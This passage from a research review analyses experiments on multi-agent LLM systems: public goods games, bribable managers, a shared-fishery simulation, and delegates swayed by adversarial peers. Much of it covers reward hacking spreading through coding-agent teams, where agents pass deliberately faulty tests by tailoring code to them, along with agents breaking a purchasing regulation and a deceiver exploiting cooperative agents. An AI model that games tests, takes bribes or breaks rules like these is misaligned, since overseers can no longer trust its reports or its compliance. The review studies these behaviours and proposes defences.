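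The difference in game rules explains much of the contrast with Hu and colleagues. Their pool triples every contribution, however many others have given, so a fixed giver never makes another agent's giving pointless, as it can in a game with a target. Fixed givers are therefore better suited to tasks where every extra contribution helps, such as adding to a shared knowledge base, than to tasks that need doing only once.

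The placement of always-generous agents also matters, at least among people. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, placed 24 players on networks in which each played with five neighbours. Four of the players were programs that always gave the maximum. When the programs were spread out so that nearly everyone had one as a neighbour, the other players gave more. When the programs were bunched together, people with two of them as neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one. Players two steps away from a program did not give more than usual, so a designer following these results would spread the programs out and not rely on generosity to spread beyond their immediate neighbours.

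A system that rewards high scorers will tend to remove its givers. Everyone in a group gets the same share of the pool, so whoever contributes least always finishes ahead. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copy the strategies of higher-scoring companions. In a population of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. With a 90% risk of loss, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models had been chosen at random. In randomly mixed populations of 30, selection instead favoured the model that gave exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. In *CoopEval* (2026), when nothing in the game supported cooperation, cooperative agents such as GPT-4o disappeared as the population adapted, and everyone's payoffs fell. Designers who want to keep fixed givers would have to exempt them from this competition.

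Fixed givers also can't deter an agent from exploiting them, since a free-rider gets the same share of the pool as everyone else. A manager with the power to punish can, as Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Hu and colleagues ran only ten rounds, too few to show whether agents would eventually exploit the givers. Long records of earlier rounds could make this more likely. In *The Memory Curse*, one uncooperative action led to retaliation, and the record of that retaliation stayed in the agents' prompts and made cooperation harder to restore.

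Someone who wants less cooperation can use the same influence. When Suri and Watts had their programs give nothing, the people around them gave less, and players were as likely to cut their giving beside a stingy neighbour as to raise it beside a generous one. Hu and colleagues never put a fixed free-rider in the same group as a fixed giver, so it isn't known which their agents would have followed. Lasting values would help here, because an agent with a settled preference for giving would be harder for a planted free-rider to discourage and would keep giving in groups whose membership its designer doesn't control.

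## Cooperative majorities, elected managers and shared resources

Unlike agents scripted to always give, ordinary cooperative agents can stop giving. A selfish agent placed among them might start to share, or the others might stop sharing. Seyedin and colleagues tested which happens by mixing models that usually cooperate with models that usually don't, with and without a manager who could punish.

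Five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each receives 20 tokens a round, and every token put into the pool returns 0.32 tokens to each player. The prompt tells agents to maximise their own earnings. In managed groups, one agent is the manager and sees what each of the others gave, while the others see only the total. The manager can spend 10 tokens a round on punishments and another 10 on rewards, and each token spent takes three from the target or gives it three. In most managed groups, the agents elect a manager every five rounds.

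The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. An agent counts as cooperating in any round in which it gives more than zero, so giving one token counts the same as giving all 20. These are the results for groups of five copies of one model with no manager:

| Model | Cooperation, no messages | Tokens given | Cooperation, with messages | Tokens given |
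|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.0 | 100% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek | 97% | 9.7 | 100% | 15.1 |
| Gemini | 55.5% | 5.6 | 93% | 18.5 |
| Grok | 4.5% | 0.4 | 95% | 19.0 |
| Qwen | 0% | 0.0 | 62% | 5.7 |

The cooperation rates are noisy. When Seyedin and colleagues repeated the condition without messages, DeepSeek's rate fell from 97% to 64% and Gemini's rose from 55.5% to 96%.

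The table also changes the meaning of one of the paper's main results, that Grok's cooperation rose from 16% (its rate in that other run) to 100% once a manager could punish it. The managed groups could exchange messages, but the groups at 16% could not. Messages alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95%, so the manager can have added very little.

### Peers without a manager

In groups made up of five of the six models, with messages and an elected manager, every combination reached 99 to 100% cooperation. Qwen contributed in every round, giving 19 tokens on average. Seyedin and colleagues call this "social norm contagion" and contrast it with the 0% cooperation in all-Qwen groups. The fairer comparison is again with all-Qwen groups that had messages, which cooperated 62% of the time without a manager and 56 to 76% of the time with one. Grouping Qwen with other models therefore affected its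 cooperation more than adding a manager from its own family, which made little difference.

To see how much of the effect came from the peers, Seyedin and colleagues ran the same mixes with messages but no manager. They also added a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen. Each group played two games:

| Group without a manager | Models that defect alone | Cooperation | Tokens given |
|---|---|---|---|
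| Four Claude, one Qwen | Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
| All but Qwen | Grok | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| All but Gemini | Grok and Qwen | 90.0% | 12.5 |
| All but DeepSeek | Grok and Qwen | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All but Grok | Qwen | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All but GPT-4o | Grok and Qwen | 84.0% | 16.8 |
| All but Claude | Grok and Qwen | 80.5% | 12.9 |

In the four groups that included both Grok and Qwen, these two models gave less as the game went on, and their contributions were drifting toward zero by round 20. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperative peers can contain one defector but not two.

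The group with every model but Grok doesn't fit this conclusion. Qwen was its only defector, yet agents in the group gave nothing in 29 of their 200 choices. If the other four models always gave something, Qwen gave nothing in 29 of its 40 choices. When grouped with four Claude agents, Qwen gave nothing in at most one of its 40 choices. Which models cooperate may therefore matter as much as how many defect. Claude agents that can talk give nearly everything, while GPT-4o gives half, so four Claudes set a higher and more uniform example than four different models do. With only two games per group, both this explanation and the rule about one defector and two are guesses.

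### Why the agents had no names

In these mixes, agents knew one another only as Agent 0 to Agent 4. Soffer and colleagues found that labels alone, whether model-family names or arbitrary colours, can change how often an agent follows its peers. Because the model names were hidden here, Qwen could not have been deferring to Claude's reputation or siding against a rival family. It could respond only to the messages and the group's results.

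Seyedin and colleagues also repeated the managed mixes with the model names visible, and cooperation didn't change. An effect would have been hard to detect, because cooperation was already close to 100% and a manager was there to maintain it. The unmanaged mixes would have been a better test. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) cites a study by Del Giudice and colleagues in which revealing the models' identities significantly reduced cooperation.

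### What a manager adds, and how managers fail

Seyedin and colleagues also tested managers without a cooperative majority, by putting one model permanently in charge of four workers from another family. Four Qwen workers cooperated 91 to 95% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. The reported spending on punishments and rewards in these games was zero. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the workers may have followed the manager's messages. None of the groups had a leader who could send messages but not punish, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

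Elections did little to keep managers accountable. Groups made up of a single model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok privately offered favours for votes only when the job came with a salary of five tokens a round. Claude and Qwen made such offers with or without the salary, and GPT-4o never did.

Bribery is a more direct threat to enforcement. Baltaji and Varshney tested it with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in groups of five with a permanent leader who could fine the others. Members could offer the leader private payments, and the leader could accept a payment and still fine whoever sent it. Luna leaders fined free riders who had offered nothing an average of 7.7 points, and those who had offered a payment an average of 1.8. Instructing the leader to put the group's earnings first lowered these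 averages to 2.3 and 0.7, but free riders who had offered a payment still received smaller fines.

Claude Haiku 5.5 members rarely offered payments, but their leaders often fined too much. A fine in this game destroys points instead of moving them to someone else, so

group earnings = points handed out + (r − 1) × contributions − fines

where r is the number by which the game multiplies the pool. At the lowest value tested, r = 1.5, a one-point fine benefits the group only if it raises contributions by more than two points. At the highest, r = 3.5, an increase of 0.4 is enough. A leader that punishes every free rider with equal severity can easily leave a group poorer.

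Baltaji and Varshney then replaced one member with a scripted free rider that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Group earnings fell in nearly every condition, usually by more than the missing contributions could explain. Publishing everyone's contributions, offers and fines generally lowered earnings further, by 12 to 15% in Luna groups under two of the three leader instructions and by 5 to 9% in Haiku groups. Luna members also offered far more payments once they could see this information.

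Cialdini and colleagues' littered-garage experiment suggests why a public record might discourage members. When free riding is public, members see what others in their group get away with. But the record showed both peers' contributions and the leader's decisions, so we can't tell which of the two discouraged them. The result is still a reason not to assume that transparency will make up for a weak enforcer.

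### Agents that share a lake

In the games so far, the prompt spelled out how giving paid off. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld that information. Their agents are villagers who fish in the same lake, and each must eat a fixed amount every round. If S fish remain after a round of fishing, the next round starts with

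S + r × S × (1 − S/300)

The stock grows fastest at 150 fish. At that size, ten villagers can sustainably catch at most 4.5 fish each per round in a rich lake (r = 0.6) and 1.5 in a poor one (r = 0.2). The villagers see one another's fishing effort and total payoff, but not the formula, and can punish one villager per round. They also propose and vote on community rules, and everyone reads the winning rule before fishing again. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first villager starves, or after 50 rounds.

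Gupta and colleagues started each villager with an altruistic motto, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as taking as much as possible before others do. In the poor lake, altruistic groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer than selfish ones, while groups of the smaller models collapsed early whatever their motto. In the rich lake, selfish groups of the smaller models often lasted longer, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved. Mixed groups did best there when the agents followed simple rules, but not consistently when they were language models. The choice of model mattered much more in the rich lake, where it explained 28% of the variation in survival and the share of altruists explained 2%.

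A majority that shows restraint is therefore not always a good example to follow. The villagers also have to discover how much restraint the lake needs, and imitation seems to be a poor way of doing that. Gupta and colleagues removed the information about peers' success, the vote, or both, in three of the models. These are the average survival times:

| What agents had | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
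| Neither | 16.2 |
| Successful peers to learn from | 17.6 |
| A vote on a shared rule | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The last figure follows from the overall average of 21.0. Groups without the vote lasted about one round longer when they could see which peers were doing well, but groups with the vote lasted about four rounds less. The villager with the highest payoff may be the one overfishing the lake. The benefit of voting also depended on the model. With only the vote, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

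In one example from the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o villagers both began with a rule of fishing at full effort. By round 10, DeepSeek-R1's rule had dropped to 60% effort, while GPT-4o's was still at 90% and did not reach 60% until round 30.

Gupta and colleagues also credit punishment with helping cooperation to develop, but they switched it off only for the rule-following agents, whose cooperation then declined. The language models could punish in every condition, so the study did not test whether punishment helped them. Gupta and colleagues describe punishment as costly to the punisher, but their list of parameters sets that cost at zero. This removes the usual problem with peer punishment, that everyone would rather leave the cost to someone else.

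### Policies, fair and unfair

A rule can also come from outside the group. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) present ProSim, a simulation that gives agents an age, income and personality. They asked the agents to rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to do things like volunteer, donate or lend someone a camera. They then added one of four policies to the prompt: a payment, a moral appeal, a rule with penalties, or news that other people were already helping.

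The rule with penalties raised willingness most consistently across the five models. Payments worked well for the human participants but reliably for only two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. News about other people, the closest of the four to peer influence, was less dependable than the rule. All of these results are stated intentions, so an agent that read about a fine for refusing and said it would comply gave up nothing by saying so.

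Unfair policies had the opposite effect. Willingness fell by 25 to 32% when the agent volunteered alongside someone who received the promised allowance while the agent got nothing, and by 19 to 23% when a low earner had to donate the same sum as people with much higher incomes. Part of the fall may have nothing to do with fairness, since being asked for 1,000 yuan the day before is itself a reason to be reluctant.

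Zhou and colleagues also report that the damage spreads. They placed 104 GPT-4o agents in a network and treated 20% of them unfairly. By round 10, most agents felt unfairly treated, and willingness to help had declined throughout the network. The main text describes this as agents observing their neighbours, but according to the appendix, when an agent met an affected neighbour, the program inserted a fixed sentence into its prompt saying that close teammates had refused to help again "after being unfairly treated by the organizers". If the agent then became less willing to help and felt more unfairly treated, it counted as affected, and the program passed the same sentence to its contacts.

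This design explains much of the wide spread. A grievance between people might fade or change as they retell it, but this one reached every agent at full strength, even when the neighbour had only heard about the unfairness. Agents averaged about 0.6 contacts a round, so a sentence that always worked would have reached most of the network before round 10. The experiment does show that GPT-4o agents tend to report less willingness to help after reading that sentence. Baltaji and Varshney's free rider is better evidence that bad conduct can erode cooperation, because the other members saw only the record of it, not a scripted account, and their contributions affected their earnings.

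The 2025 paper also names perceived unfairness as the mechanism. But each agent rated perceived unfairness and its own willingness together, so a correlation between them can't show which caused the other. The abstract of the published version, *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2026), omits the claim about the mechanism.

### When a cooperative majority is enough

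Qwen gave nothing when left to maximise its earnings without communicating, but it had no instruction to exploit anyone, and a few messages were enough to make it give something most of the time. An agent with a firmer aim is harder to influence. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) put one Gemma 3 agent instructed to deceive among three instructed to be benevolent. Each round, an agent could harvest apples or do unpaid cleaning that kept the apples growing. When the agents could not talk, the deceiver earned 3.8 points a round and the others earned 2.1. Communication raised the deceiver's earnings to 7.1 and lowered the others' to 1.4. The deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the others cleaned more than they had when nobody could talk.

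The benevolent agents could not keep the deceiver from the apples. In a two-player game, where an agent can stop cooperating with a partner who cheats, messages helped the honest agents, and deceivers died out in simulations that let successful types spread. A cooperative majority is therefore much stronger when it can withhold benefits from agents that don't contribute.

Giving every member the power to punish is a less promising substitute. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents could pay to punish one another after each round of a public goods game. This did not improve cooperation among models of any size, because the agents punished the wrong targets. Some of ProSim's models punished unfair behaviour sensibly, but their prompt told them which division of the money was fair.

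Designers also can't assume that most agents will cooperate. Anagnou and Salge cite a public goods experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less than some older kinds of model. A group built from such reasoning models might have no cooperative majority to follow.

A majority that gives generously and openly is probably enough to get one new agent to cooperate, if that agent has no fixed intention to exploit the group. If there are several free riders, or one determined one, a group whose benefits go to everybody needs a way to exclude or penalise them. Agents that share a resource also need an explicit rule about how much to take, because copying the most successful member can make the resource collapse sooner. Any agent that enforces such rules must itself be checked, and fixed penalties that it can't waive in return for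 a payment would be safer than letting it decide each fine.

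## How cheating spreads through teams of coding agents

Automated tests check the work of many coding agents. A test runs the code that an agent submits, compares the results with the expected ones, and accepts or rejects the work. If the test is wrong or incomplete, an agent can pass by exploiting the flaw instead of doing the task. This is usually called reward hacking. If other agents see the cheat, they may copy it.

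*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this copying in 17 preregistered experiments, meaning that the design and predictions were recorded before each one began. The experiments cover six frontier models, five of them from OpenAI, and 20,111 agents. That total counts an agent again in every round, so there were at most about 12,400 separate agents. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for four fifths of the 20,111.

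The problems come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark built by putting errors into the tests of ordinary programming problems. A test might require a function to report that 7 is not prime. Correct code always fails such a test, so an agent that passes has almost certainly cheated. Vaid instructed agents not to bypass the tests or tailor their code to them, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the fault.

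### One sentence about acceptance

Luna agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record, a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. In the first round the record was empty, so the agents had no cheats to copy, but 33% of them (133 of 408) still cheated.

The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%), while team agents with an empty record who did not read it cheated in only 4 of 68 (6%). Being in a team seems to have contributed nothing at this stage, although Vaid describes the cheating as emerging spontaneously in teams. In a later experiment, agents with an empty record almost never cheated, whether their team had 7 members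 (0 of 155 agents) or 256 (2 of 159).

The sentence describes how the checking works without permitting cheating, and the instructions still included the rule against it. Agents may have inferred that passing was what really counted. Zhong and colleagues had already found that small changes in wording greatly affect how often models cheat, at least in models from 2025. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of problems under a loosely worded prompt, but on 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test.

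### Permission and method

In the later rounds of the team experiment, 94% of agents that could see an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that could see only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. Some problems were probably more tempting than others, and agents working on those would have been more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat anyway.

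A later experiment avoided this problem by planting the cheats. These are the percentages of agents that cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The effect is still large, and most of it comes from the first agent that cheats. In Asch's classroom experiments, by contrast, one person contradicting the subject had almost no influence.

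An accepted cheat could influence an agent in two ways. It suggests that the system tolerates cheating, which Vaid calls permission. It also shows the agent a method, namely working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. To separate the two, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed what the agents read about it. These are the results for Luna, taken from several experiments:

| What the agents saw | Cheated |
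|---|---|
| No cheat, nothing about acceptance | 6% |
| No cheat, acceptance sentence | 44% |
| Cheat, no label and no acceptance sentence | 64% |
| Cheat with the label "accepted" only | 81% |
| Cheat with the acceptance sentence only | 88% |
| Cheat with both | 96% |
| Accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |

Seeing a cheat with no sign of approval raised the cheating rate from 6% to 64%, a larger increase than the acceptance sentence produced by itself. Adding approval raised the rate to 96%. Permission and method therefore both matter, and Vaid's emphasis on acceptance understates the importance of the method.

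The last row fits this reading. The note also said that the cheat's author had been penalised, but the rate fell only to about the level for an unlabelled cheat. Reversing the acceptance seems to have withdrawn the permission but done little to deter the agents, who could still read the code.

Fewer agents cheated when a reviewer, rather than the automated system, rejected earlier cheats. An AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record with the reviewer's decisions, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated. When the rejection label came from the automated system, most agents copied the cheat. One possible reason is that agents could run the tests themselves and see that the code passed, so an automatic rejection made little sense, while a reviewer can reject passing code for cheating.

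The effects of some edits to the record don't fit well with the idea that acceptance works as permission. Labeling the record as information only lowered GPT-4.1's rate just slightly, from 86% to 80%. Adding a note that the test was faulty had a much larger effect, lowering the rate from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 61% to 32% for Terra, though only from 95% to 81% for Luna. Some agents may have believed that the test described what the code should do, and taken the accepted solution as confirmation. If so, they partly misunderstood the task, although the instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests in any case.

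Agents' written reasoning often cited the fact that an earlier cheat had been accepted. One agent wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid treats this as weaker evidence than the label experiments, because written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a choice. Vaid also measured an internal pattern in Llama 3.1 8B associated with permission to cheat. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (reading that cheating is allowed), the model scored 0.49 when shown a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when shown an unlabelled one. The confidence intervals overlap, and the unlabelled cheat alone accounts for most of the rise, so this measurement adds little evidence.

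Agents copied the cheat even when it did not appear to come from a peer. When Vaid presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it again, compared with all 84 when it appeared as a teammate's work. This resembles Hu and Qu's finding that wrong answers sway small models even when the answers are not attributed to anyone. How the cheat was written had a larger effect. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. This may explain a weak result in the first experiment, where a ready-made cheat raised cheating among lone agents only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing it to an accepted teammate made no difference.

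### When breaking the rule takes no skill

Agents can't learn how to break a rule from their peers if they already know how. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested such a case with twelve models acting as purchasing assistants. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much as those without it. To break the rule, an agent only had to recommend a cheaper supplier. Across different wordings of the rule and different fines, the models complied between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

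When the fine was small and unlikely, reading that a peer had been caught and fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% in Gemini 3 Flash. Reading that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two models, Nemotron 3 Super (by 41 percentage points) and Grok (by 28).

Part of this asymmetry may be a floor effect, since some models complied so rarely under a small fine that bad news could barely lower their compliance further. The prompt also described the regulation neutrally, as one "covering purchases" above a certain value, so agents could have learned from news of a fine that the rule was binding, as well as that someone was enforcing it.

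Punishing a peer worked much better here than in Vaid's audit experiment. The agent already had the cheap suppliers on its list, so news of a fine gave it a reason to comply without teaching it how to cheat. In Vaid's experiment, the record that reported the penalty also contained working code for the cheat. Publicising a punishment probably works better when the details of the offence are left out.

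An urgent deadline influenced the purchasing agents more than news about their peers did. When an employee mentioned such a deadline, the fine was small, and the agents had no extra instruction to obey the law, all twelve models obeyed the law 9% of the time or less.

### New problems and fresh agents

Vaid next tested whether agents that had seen an accepted cheat would cheat again on a different problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% did, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty.

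The earlier record and the agent's own first solution were still in the context window, so this result could occur without any lasting change in the agent. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty record. With 168 agents in each group, chance could easily produce this seven-point gap, but a real effect of up to about 17 points would also fit the data. Like the experiment in which agents met strangers after playing with always-generous partners, this one shows little sign of internalisation.

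The new problem was also a programming problem with one faulty test, so the experiment doesn't show that cheating carries over to other kinds of misconduct. Designers could remove most of the influence of earlier cheating by starting a new conversation for each task, but this wouldn't stop the 32% of agents that cheated without having seen any.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent worked on one problem for several rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time.

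On the first of the two problems, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The planted cheater can't have caused most of the initial 11%, because at most six of the 191 ordinary agents in each network, or about 3%, were its neighbours. The rest may have come from agents seeing others fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the test cheated 14% of the time, compared with 0% for agents with an empty record. An agent that sees everyone fail may conclude that honest work won't pass and find a way to cheat without help. Both this and copying probably contributed to the growth in later rounds.

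No agent cheated in any of the 3,055 submissions on the second problem, which make up a third of all submissions in this experiment. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the problem, and all the evidence that it spreads through a network comes from the first one. The submissions on the second problem came from separate networks, so they don't show whether cheating persists after an agent has learned it.

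Vaid also compared clustered networks, in which an agent's neighbours were usually neighbours of one another, with networks whose links were random. Cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but there were too few networks for this difference to mean much.

### Honest warnings

Honest agents can also influence their peers. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated when the record contained an unlabelled cheat. Only 18 of 84 did when an honest agent also posted a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and repeated the rule. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect (53 of 84), perhaps because seeing the code was already enough to persuade agents to cheat.

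Where the warning appeared also mattered. When an honest agent wrote in the record itself that it had stopped because of the fault, copying barely changed (78 of 84, compared with 81 without the note). But that record marked the cheat as accepted, which makes any warning less effective. In Vaid's comparison of chat warnings, 20% of agents cheated after the same warning if the cheat had no label, and 82% if it was labelled "accepted".

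A second warning removed most of the cheating that remained after the first. With one unlabelled cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid didn't report how well two warnings work against an accepted cheat, which would be more useful to know for a team whose tests have already let a cheat through.

In the networks, warnings from the 64 honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. Honest agents made up a quarter of each network by design, which is a large share.

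The warnings were all true, so these experiments don't show whether agents would have checked them. An agent that gives up a working but dishonest solution whenever a teammate objects could give up an honest one just as easily.

### Why models differ

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in Vaid's experiments that never cheated. When the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had clearly understood the situation rather than just failed to copy the code. The five OpenAI models and two small open models all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

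Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found almost the opposite ordering. (This is not the team that planted generous agents in the public goods game.) They trained small open models until the models cheated by tampering with the testing process, then showed those models' accepted solutions to other models working on different problems. A solution counted as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check.

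These are the percentages of cheats after a model had seen ten solutions from one of the cheating agents. The second column covers only the cases in which the model's first solution failed, after which it could read the error report and try again:

| Model | First attempt | Retries after failing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 |
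| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because a model that cheats successfully on its first attempt doesn't need to retry. This probably explains why Claude Opus 4.7 scores so much lower in the second column.

One reason for the conflict with Vaid's results is that Hu and colleagues' prompt did not ban cheating, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 had a clear rule to follow in Vaid's experiments. Hu and colleagues' prompt presented the teammates' solutions as a library of work that had passed, and the trick that spread best looked like an ordinary supporting file for the tests. A model could have copied it without breaking an instruction or even noticing that it was a cheat. A trick that looked less innocent spread much less, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying it 15 to 19% of the time.

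In these studies, Claude Opus 5 copied far less at the first attempt than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's models may have improved. OpenAI's may have worsened. OpenAI reports in its documentation that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

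But changes between versions can't be the whole explanation, because the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also copied accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments. Seeing honest code fail may matter more. Vaid's agents could run the tests before submitting, and no correct solution could pass them. Hu and colleagues' agents had no such feedback on their first attempt. Once GPT-5.5 could see its code fail, it also began to cheat.

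### How a cheat grows or dies out

Hu and colleagues also studied how cheating spread along chains of agents. Each agent read several accepted solutions from the agent before it, and only the first agent came from a model trained to cheat. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On problems that a model usually failed, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some.

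Their analysis explains why difficulty matters. Suppose a small share x of the accepted solutions are cheats, and each agent reads k of them. The chance that it reads a cheat is then about k × x. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats after reading one cheat, and u the probability that an agent that has read only honest work solves the problem. The share of cheats among the next accepted solutions is about

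R × x, where R = k × θ / u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is about 0.6 if honest agents solve 80% of the problems and 1.7 if they solve 30%. R is higher in the second case because agents produce fewer honest solutions for others to read, not because they are more willing to cheat.

The cheats also became more persuasive as they passed from agent to agent, although nobody had told the agents to improve them. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, later versions more often had code comments justifying the trick, and the trick was embedded in otherwise normal code. Hu and colleagues showed other models five solutions from the sixth agent in one of these chains. Qwen3 235B copied the cheat 67% of the time, compared with 12% for the original version, and Claude Opus 4.7 copied it 41% of the time, compared with 15%. This supports the view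 that the justification for a cheat, as well as its method, affects whether models copy it, though the better disguise could also explain the difference.

Cheating can also spread through plans. When one of the agents trained to cheat wrote the plan and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the code, Llama cheated on 16% of problems at the first attempt, although it had almost never copied that agent's code. This is closer to following instructions than to conformity, since a plan sets out what an agent should do.

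### Keeping cheats out of the record

AI reviewers block most cheats, but the label "accepted" can influence them too. Hu and colleagues found that most reviewers let through more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary tests. All the reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

A reviewer will help more if its rejections remove code from the record. By the same reasoning as before, if a reviewer removes a share b of the cheats and wrongly removes a share f of the genuine solutions, R becomes R × (1 − b) / (1 − f). A reviewer that removes 90% of the cheats and 10% of the genuine solutions would lower R from 1.7 to about 0.2. In Vaid's experiment, other agents could still read rejected cheats. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting them stops the spread, and the results so far give good reason to expect it would help.

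Vaid also recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding every test cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at ordinary problems. Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved their performance, but prevented only some kinds of cheating. Keeping a separate set of hidden tests for the final decision would let agents use the visible ones while they work. A cheat tailored to the visible tests would then usually enter the record as a failure, if it entered at all.

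## Conformity in delegation, workplace teams and agent social networks

Vaid's coding teams did work that companies already give to agents, but the experimenter supplied the faulty tests and many of the cheats. Other studies come closer to systems in use, covering agents that consult others before deciding for a person, teams that divide up a job, and social networks where agents post. Conformity clearly matters when one agent decides after hearing others. It explains little of what goes wrong in the teams, and the network data mostly can't show whether agents are conforming.

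### One agent deciding for a person

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests a delegate, an agent that reads the opinions of five peers and gives the final answer. Some peers answer honestly and add a one-sentence reason. The others have secret instructions to argue for the same wrong option.

Some of the questions come with a short passage that settles the answer. In one, a man throws a bottle at a bartender who has refused to serve him, and the question is who started the fight. These are the delegates' accuracies on one set of such questions, in percent, with the delegate and its peers all running on the same model:

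| Model | Alone | Two opposing peers | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91 | 83 | 76 | 68 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94 | 73 | 48 | 33 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 96 | 77 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 98 | 91 | 75 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 98 | 79 | 60 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91 | 89 | 78 | 65 | 52 |

A delegate that always took the majority's answer would score zero against three or more opposing peers. All six models scored much higher than that against three, so they were also using the passage. But against five, even GPT-4o answered about half of the questions wrong, though it was almost never wrong when it answered alone.

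Unanimous opposition lowered accuracy more when the passage didn't settle the answer and the right response was to say so. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell from 98% when it answered alone to 24%, and Gemma 3 12B's fell from 93% to 1%. Reasoning helped only partly. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, facing five opposing GPT-4o peers, scored 72% when the passage settled the answer and 28% when it didn't, compared with 99% on both when all the peers were honest.

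These losses probably overstate how readily the delegates conform. Their prompt began "Based on the responses generated by other agents, choose the correct answer", so a delegate that follows five unanimous peers is partly doing what it was told. It also had no chance to answer before reading the others' answers or to explain its decision. But real delegates may well get similar instructions, so the losses still matter in practice.

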